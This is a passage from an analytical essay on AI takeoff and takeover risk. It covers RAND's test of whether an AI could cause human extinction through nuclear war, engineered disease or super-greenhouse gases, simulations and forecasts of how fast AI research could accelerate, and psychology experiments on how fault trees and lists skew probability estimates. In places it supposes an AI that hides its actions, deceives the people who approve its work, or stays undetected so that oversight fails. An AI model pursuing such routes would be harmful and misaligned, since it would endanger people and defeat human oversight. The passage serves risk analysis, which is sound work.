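RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* used the method in reverse, working out concrete ways for an AI to kill everybody and trying to show that none would succeed. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes its design in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. One sound scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

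They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war failed the test because some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the darkened skies, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads. The analysts could neither show that an AI would succeed with an engineered disease nor rule it out. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

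Of the three routes to extinction, heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the atmosphere far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The analysts added that it was unclear how AI would help cause it. They had tried to rule out all three routes and clearly ruled out only one. Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to achieve, describes the obstacles fairly but sounds more reassuring than that result.

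In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is currently an obstacle to any quick attempt. As The Sociable explains, power stations and data centres would probably shut down once enough of the people who run them had died. An AI would first need robots that could do that work, so this requirement, like most of the mechanisms on Grace's list, depends on the level of technology.

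RAND tested whether extinction was possible and did not test speed. A scheme that required fifty years of hidden production would refute its hypothesis. Most people would call it a hard takeoff if an AI took control of every government within a week, but that would not refute the hypothesis if the population were left alive.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes the related objection that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. The reply adds that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a good reason to study control instead of extinction. But Germany already had an army and an air force, so the example doesn't address the harder,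 disputed question of how a program would get anything comparable.

The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. A commenter answered that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step would be to name a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory had mentioned manipulating the media and hiring people, but had not developed either into a route RAND could check.

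### How much time can intelligence save?

Trial and error is the most likely source of delay in Yudkowsky's story, and a recent simulation quantifies it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of route to a fast catastrophe. In the first, a dangerous system already exists and the AI only has to get control of it, as in RAND's nuclear scenario. In the second, everything decisive happens on computers, as in the opening of Gwern's story. In the third, the AI has to invent something physical, as in Yudkowsky's story.

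The simulated agent tries to raise a score by testing hypotheses one at a time. Some tests raise the score and others waste time, and some hypotheses can be tested only after earlier tests succeed. Intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would raise the score, each pick succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r.

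Intelligence therefore matters more when good hypotheses are rare. If half of them are good, the superintelligent agent succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary one, so it is 1.7 times as fast. If only one in twenty is good, it is 6.2 times as fast. For a fixed set of hypotheses, its advantage cannot exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1).

Luuk ran six scenarios a hundred times each. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make every improvement it could find.

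| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, good hypotheses easy to find | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Little knowledge, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with delays for approval | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with delays for approval | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

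Luuk uses the first two rows to pose a dilemma for anyone who argues for a fast takeoff. Their argument requires intelligence to make a large difference and the whole process to be short. The speed-up is only 1.8-fold when good hypotheses are easy to find, because the ordinary agent finishes quickly as well. It rises to 7.5-fold when they are hard to find, but only because the ordinary agent slows down, while the superintelligent agent takes 13 units instead of 12. If the task also requires new physical technology, every test is slow, however large the speed-up. Luuk accepts that purely digital routes can avoid the dilemma, because tests there are quick even when good hypotheses are rare.

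If the remaining discoveries are easy, they will come quickly whoever makes them, even if superintelligence speeds them up only a little. This case weakens the idea that superintelligence would be the reason for the speed, but it helps a sceptic less than it seems to. The case where the discoveries are hard is more useful, because people do confuse a large speed-up with a short time.

How slow the physical case is depends on how long each test takes, which can't be determined from the simulation. The superintelligent agent needs the equivalent of about ten physical tests, and the ordinary one about 88. At a day per test, that is ten days versus three months, and at a month per test, it is ten months versus more than seven years. Luuk gives drug development as an example of slow testing: making a compound takes days or weeks, checking whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical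 trials take years. An AI building a machine wouldn't need clinical trials, but it might need far more than ten tests. Even at one a day, a thousand tests in a row would take almost three years.

Most of the other results follow from the assumptions. The ninefold ceiling is the ratio of the two values Luuk chose for β, and no one has measured β for human scientists. With a baseline agent that picks the best hypothesis about once in a hundred tries, the speed-up in the physical case without approval delays rises to 55-fold. Both agents also think instantly, so thinking a million times faster would give no advantage. Neither agent gets better at choosing hypotheses, although Luuk says that hypotheses which unlock others represent self-improvement "in miniature".

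Luuk says the model's strongest structural assumption is that the length of a test is fixed. A clever agent might design experiments that answer several questions at once or build instruments that make later tests faster. Luuk rightly replies that new methods need testing too, but concedes that the simulation leaves out the time these methods could save afterwards.

Yudkowsky's story depends on replacing tests with thought, a possibility Luuk discusses separately. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that reasoning becomes knowledge only once experiments confirm it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But people can act on a prediction before anyone confirms it. The designers of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima trusted their calculations enough to skip a full test. They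 did test the more complicated plutonium design before using it, and both designs drew on years of laboratory measurements. The machines in Yudkowsky's story seem much closer to the plutonium case.

Adding approval delays to the digital scenario makes the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent agent had wasted so little time before. It still finishes in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. The simulation gives the agents no way around the delays, but an AI that could deceive the people giving approval might find one.

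### The chess reply

Luuk and RAND both examine routes that people have thought of. Defenders of the fast-takeover view often reply that a smarter agent would find a better one, and they use chess as an analogy. An amateur whose opening has won every game so far asks how Magnus Carlsen, long the world's best player, could beat it. A friend can't name the winning moves, and the amateur has an answer to every suggestion. The friend is still right to expect Carlsen to win, and can't be expected to name the moves, because anyone who could predict them would play as well as Carlsen. Yudkowsky said something similar about his own protein story, writing that he might come up with something better if he had 19,000 years to think.

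The reply is correct about what a failed route proves. But confidence in Carlsen rests on thousands of recorded games under fixed rules, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with some rented or stolen computers against people who control nearly everything else. One commenter therefore suggested that humanity is really Carlsen, which goes too far because the analogy is about skill. Still, starting resources matter, since even the most skilled player can't checkmate with only a king.

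People who use the reply should still become less confident when a story they counted as evidence turns out to be fatally flawed. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a superintelligence could take over quickly. They think the protein story has a 10% chance of being sound, and they would be certain of their view if it were. Finding a fatal flaw in the story should then lower their confidence to 56%. That drop is small, but if their confidence shouldn't drop at all, the story was never evidence for their view. If more routes fail, and each was a serious candidate, their confidence should keep falling.

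The chess reply also does not settle how quickly an AI could gain physical power. Carlsen might beat the amateur in twenty moves or in eighty, and some things take a minimum number of moves whoever is playing. A knight, for example, needs six to get from one corner of the board to the opposite one. Examining routes to physical power can reveal similar minimums, which a more intelligent AI could get around only by finding a route that avoids them. A sceptic therefore gains little by refuting routes one at a time and would do better to look for a delay that they all share. Slow physical tests are one candidate, but they would do little to delay an AI that could take over working robots and factories.

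## Dated forecasts of automated AI research

An AI that only does AI research avoids most of those physical tests, because its experiments run on computers. Forecasters have therefore been more willing to put dates on the steps from human-level to superhuman AI than on those from software to factories. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027.

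The dates for that last year are based on a companion document (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a "superhuman coder" would exist in March 2027 and estimates how long the remaining steps would take. It holds the computing power used for training fixed, so all the progress has to come from better software.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Time to the next milestone if only humans did the research | Median date | Date in the scenario |
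|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for the whole job of the best researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far outperform the best researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
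| Artificial superintelligence | Far outperform the best human at every mental task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

A speed-up of 5 means that one week of research with the AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. Dividing the human-only time by the speed-up gives the calendar time. For example, people alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. With a speed-up of 5 that step takes almost ten months, and with a speed-up of 25 it takes about two. The AI improves along the way, so a simulation raises the speed-up gradually from 5 to 25, which gives a median of three or four months. The later steps need far more research, but the speed-up grows even faster, so the last step takes only about two months.

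In the scenario, superintelligence arrives four months after the superhuman researcher, which makes this a hard takeoff in capability. The forecast is much less definite. Its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and humans working without AI could need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years for the last step. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of one year for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

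### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because somebody would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. They estimated separately how much fast coding would help a company concentrate its computers on the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, waste fewer runs and test more at once. They also applied a reduction because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplying the factors gave an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, and they settled on 5.

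The same kind of breakdown gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman researcher. This felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland, so they turned to surveys. They first imagined a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast on the same computers. Six AI safety researchers had been asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the power. The imagined company would therefore work about 7 times as fast as usual (30 times 22%). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it for the loss of diversity, which gave 26. A survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies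 led to 24 after adjustments, so Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25.

The six answers ranged from 20% of usual speed to no slowdown. If each tenfold cut in computing power slows research by the same factor, the 7 becomes about 3 with an answer of 20% and 30 with an answer of no slowdown. The final figure of 25 could therefore be several times too high or too low, even if everything else is right.

Preferring the surveys was still sensible. The five people from AI companies put the overall speed-up at only about 5 when asked directly, although the factors they estimated separately multiplied to about 14. But the figure of 5 for the superhuman coder came from the same kind of multiplication, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among its weaknesses.

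The human-only durations have even less support. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 19 years on an assumption that, at the 2025 pace, it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match its best. Those five years increase the total by half, from 10 years to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

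### The equation behind the forecasts

That calculation assumes, like most recent models of an intelligence explosion, that every doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same proportional improvement. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of computers can do. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, monthly research effort is proportional to A, provided that copies working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r).

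Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there is twice as much AI labour to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes 0.79 times as long. If the first takes three months, the next takes 2.4 and the one after that 1.9, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 months in total. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress keeps slowing.

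The table applies the equation to a first doubling of three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time to the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | No limit |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 3.6 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 13 months | 15 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 months | 11 months |

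Over a limited range, the time a given gain takes doesn't change dramatically when r reaches 1. A thousandfold gain takes 3.6 years when r is 0.9 and 2.5 years when r is 1. People usually argue about whether r is above or below 1, because that decides whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it were one month instead of three, all the times in the last two columns would shrink by two thirds.

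Nobody expects A to become infinite, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a model in which it does is useful if it fits a substantial part of the curve before growth reaches a limit. It also notes that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, in which the same computers run more and more workers of unchanged quality. An AI could also make itself more intelligent, so progress might be faster than the equation predicts.

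### What is r?

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early model with this kind of feedback through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He used it to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of mental tasks to all of them. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess was that the effective compute used for training would have to grow 10,000-fold in that time, which is just over 13 doublings, or one every 2.7 months on average. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that earlier forecasts had assumed steady progress in algorithms and hardware, whereas Davidson made both depend on research spending. Part of the speed he forecast therefore comes from buying more and better chips, which the software equation excludes.

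Davidson then studied the software loop by itself in two 2025 papers at the research organisation Forethought, one with Daniel Eth and the other with Houlden. Eth and Davidson assumed that AI research was fully automated and asked whether r would be above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated r mainly from how quickly developers have cut the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they then raised the estimate because better software also makes AI more capable. That adjustment is needed but much harder to measure than the saving in computing power.

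Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it down. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial, partly because companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI workers.

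Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed much higher returns. In the case that leads to their figure of 19 years, 0.6 doublings of research multiply the speed of progress by five, which implies an r of about 4. Their slower case, which leads to 60 years, implies an r of 2.3. They said these values are higher than Davidson's best guess of 2 because they put more weight on jumps in the quality of research. Their r counts doublings in the speed of research, so it differs slightly from Ho and Whitfill's, but that difference doesn't justify the higher numbers.

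Critics often point to rising costs. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

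Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, so the argument depends on how steeply the required research effort rises. The loop slows down only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much effort as the last. At an r of 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort, so growth still accelerates.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a broader case on the same blog in September 2026. According to Noahpinion, he argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in AI ability would add less speed, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet of an acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, disputed this for one company in a later report. Naam's argument about diminishing returns also concerns r. His argument about computing power raises a separate problem, because the equation counts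 only research labour.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

Chan and colleagues estimate that if an AI could match top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. But these AI researchers would have to share a fixed supply of computing power for their experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labour and experimental computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. Research output rises 266-fold if the elasticity is 2 and 32-fold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output cannot double, however much labour grows. A software-only explosion is therefore impossible if the elasticity stays well below 1 and nothing else makes experiments more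 productive.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that such an explosion can't happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But some methods work only in small models, so even a million small experiments might not show what works in large ones.

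Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that computing power would become the bottleneck, but they expect the AI to get around it by choosing better experiments, a skill they call "research taste". Eight of their friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind answered a survey, and the median answer was that a company staffed only by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only by its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to the choice of experiments. They suggest that the best possible taste could be worth at least another factor of 1,000 beyond the best humans, because they see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range.

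The survey supports the idea that taste matters, though friends at two companies are a small and selective sample. It provides almost no support for the factor of 1,000, just as the gap between a town's best runner and its average one is little evidence of how fast anything could run. Even perfect taste would not remove the need for experiments whose results no one can predict.

### Better workers and shorter cycles

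Measuring software progress with a single efficiency number implies that more copies can always make up for lower quality. This has the odd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this example to argue for separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do if only efficiency improves, while improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks. The overall returns, r*, are therefore the smaller of the returns on capability and on efficiency.

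The paper estimates capability returns from the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and takes the speed of efficiency gains from earlier studies. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress explodes in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and learning the true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes.

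The 49% is the probability of an explosion, which here means growth that eventually keeps accelerating, however gently. Such growth need not be a hard takeoff. In the simple equation, an r of 1.07 shortens each doubling by only about 4%, so if the first doubling takes three months, the model takes more than five years to reach its limit. The paper also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so its estimate does not account for the bottleneck discussed above.

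*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also changes the equation, by including the time one cycle of improvement takes. A discovery doesn't improve the AI researchers until someone builds it into the system that does the research. The paper shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless this "generation time" shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation becomes. If a company can't shorten the cycle any further, the faster-than-exponential phase will probably end.

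The size of this effect depends on the length of the shortest possible cycle. When r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes three months, the equation gives 11 days for the tenth. But training runs can now last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out. If each cycle took at least three months and brought just one doubling, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) would take 30 months instead of 13. With a one-month minimum, it would take about 15 months. A company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, though no one knows how far that would work.

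### The successor to the *AI 2027* model

The takeoff forecast started with a superhuman coder in March 2027. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, used a separate model to estimate when that coder would arrive (*Timelines Forecast*, 2025). One version of the model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It allowed for the possibility that each doubling of that length would come sooner than the last. The pseudonymous blogger titotal examined this assumption closely in a 2025 critique of the model.

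An accelerating curve can produce an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the task length becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, whether today's AI can do one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. With its other settings at their medians, the model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 using the accelerating curve and in September 2028 using an ordinary exponential one.

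AI Futures Project defends an accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured length must eventually become infinite. This may well be true, but it doesn't establish how fast the curve accelerates, and the forecast date depends on that.

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one. It reported that the old timelines model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the early years. With median settings, the new model moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from the smaller effect of early automation. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, and accounting for the computing power needed for experiments added one more.

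In the new model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Whether that last stage accelerates depends mainly on whether the AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. In the simple equation, this roughly corresponds to r falling from about 2 to about 0.8.

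The uncertainty around that median is wide. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. The new model also lets the supply of computing power grow, which helps when taste alone wouldn't be enough. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, put the chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding at 30%, and within three years at 60%. Kokotajlo wrote that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any particular setting. The median's shift from accelerating to slowing supports his view, since it came mostly from a new way of estimating taste.

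AI Futures Project revised the model several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates about a year and a half earlier because of faster progress in coding. In August, the group began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly, which slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. It also added two ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, one based on how much AI already speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave much the same date as the method based on task lengths, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

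The model turned out to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

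Filtering the simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right and only its settings were off. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons, which would make their later course a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion. The speed-up put reality five months ahead of the original scenario on this measure, but that doesn't show that the 2025 timelines model was right, because its high early speed-ups came partly from a bug.

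### A forecast or a proof of possibility?

Kokotajlo and colleagues intended AI 2027 as a forecast. They call the scenario their best guess, describe it as one of many possible futures, and write that their "goal is predictive accuracy". In November 2025 they added that they didn't know when AI would reach human level. They said 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later.

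The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, 2029 a 12% chance and 2030 a 10% chance, and spreads the rest over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median falls in 2030. A story has to be set in a particular year, so readers can easily mistake that year for its authors' median.

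The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a dated story written as a recommendation. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The group considers this plan plausible enough to aim for but doesn't predict that it will happen.

The takeoff forecast is weaker proof that a hard takeoff is possible than its detail suggests. A critic of Yudkowsky's protein story can check how quickly a laboratory delivers an order, but the forecast estimates that the step to superintelligence would take 95 years of human research without describing what the researchers would discover. If fixed computers can't support a superintelligence, no speed-up will produce one. The forecast expresses doubt about such questions as a wide range of durations, which is a proper way to make a forecast but doesn't prove that a route to superintelligence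 exists.

Its dates and numbers do make the scenario possible to score, an advantage over Bostrom's undated phases. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75% in July 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a harsher assessment of one of the most important measures, the length of real research tasks AI can complete. Using OpenAI's data on its own work, Naam finds that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projected.

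Both comparisons cover the years before the takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half instead of one year. The calculation assumes that the same 65% would apply once AI did the research, but the pace would then depend on r and on the supply of computing power for experiments.

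## Experiments on how lists and stories change people's probability estimates

*AI 2027* presents one detailed story, while Barrett and Baum's fault tree is a branching diagram. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how both formats affect people's probability judgments, mostly using familiar subjects such as cars, elections and illness.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) set out the reasons a car might not start, using the same kind of diagram as Barrett and Baum. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each branch caused. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. All participants read in the instructions that the named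 categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average share of failures that each group put there:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", shortened tree | Share needed to match the full tree |
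|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the top row made only about a sixth of the necessary adjustment. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

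The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since they made about 40% of the adjustment, though the sample was small, with 16 mechanics compared with 13 who saw the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

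Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes left out of a fault tree. People may fail to think of causes they can't see, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust an official-looking tree to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow blamed mainly the failure to think of unseen causes, and to a lesser extent uncertainty about the branches. If they are right, the boxes marked "other" in Barrett and Baum's tree won't make readers give enough weight to what is missing.

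As with Dung's two lists, leaving out an obstacle makes a hard takeoff look too likely, and leaving out a mechanism makes it look too unlikely. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short list of ways for an AI to gain power might therefore leave readers less worried than a longer one would. The study doesn't show how seeing a short list compares with seeing no list.

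The car experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent, but it doesn't show which tree gave more accurate ones, because the right-hand column of the table comes from other people's guesses and not from breakdown records. For takeoff, nobody has a full tree to compare with.

A complete list of parts can still leave out what connects them. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the builders had not separated the systems' electrical cables. Obstacles to an AI takeover can also fail together. Detection, legal action and refusal to trade all depend on people noticing what the AI is doing, so an AI that stays hidden avoids all three.

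### Dividing one possibility into several

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing a branch in two made people think it mattered more. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general explanation of such effects. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

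s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of A can remind people of cases they had overlooked and make the named cases more prominent. Either effect raises s(A).

Suppose someone gives "hard takeoff" a support of 2 and "soft takeoff" a support of 8, and so judges a hard takeoff 20% likely. Without providing any new information about AI, an advocate can raise that probability to 36% by replacing "hard takeoff" with three named mechanisms, each with a support of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A sceptic can then lower the probability to 24%, also without new information, by dividing soft takeoff into parts with a total support of 14.

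In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". They may have taken the longer wording as a hint about what mattered. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. A digit from someone's telephone number can't be a hint, yet the estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found a related bias in doctors. When given short descriptions of patients, the physicians tended to discount possibilities that the question didn't name.

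If these findings carry over to takeoff, the way a survey divides up the possibilities could influence its readers' estimates. Sotala's 2016 list had three sudden ways for an AI to gain a decisive advantage and one gradual way. Support theory predicts that readers would give the sudden ways more weight than if he had combined them into a single entry. Barrett and Baum's tree should have less of this effect, because it lists the same three mechanisms under both hard and soft takeoff.

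Later experiments make the prediction less certain. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered the judged probability. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from disease. Tversky and Koehler's version of support theory can't explain that result.

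In six studies, Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found that listing the parts of an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of those parts easily. They argue that extra detail makes an event seem less simple, which people take as a sign that it is unlikely. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012) reports that consumers who imagined reasons for a product to fail judged failure more likely than those who imagined none, but that beyond some point, imagining more reasons lowered their estimates.

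A longer list doesn't reliably inflate an estimate. Readers who have never considered how an AI could earn money might raise their estimate after seeing ten ways, while people who have argued about those ways for years might keep or lower theirs. Odd entries could also make a list less persuasive. Grace's readers proposed a secret society of devoted helpers alongside freelance work and hacking, and someone who finds the society absurd may consider the whole category less likely.

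### A stated cause makes an outcome seem likelier

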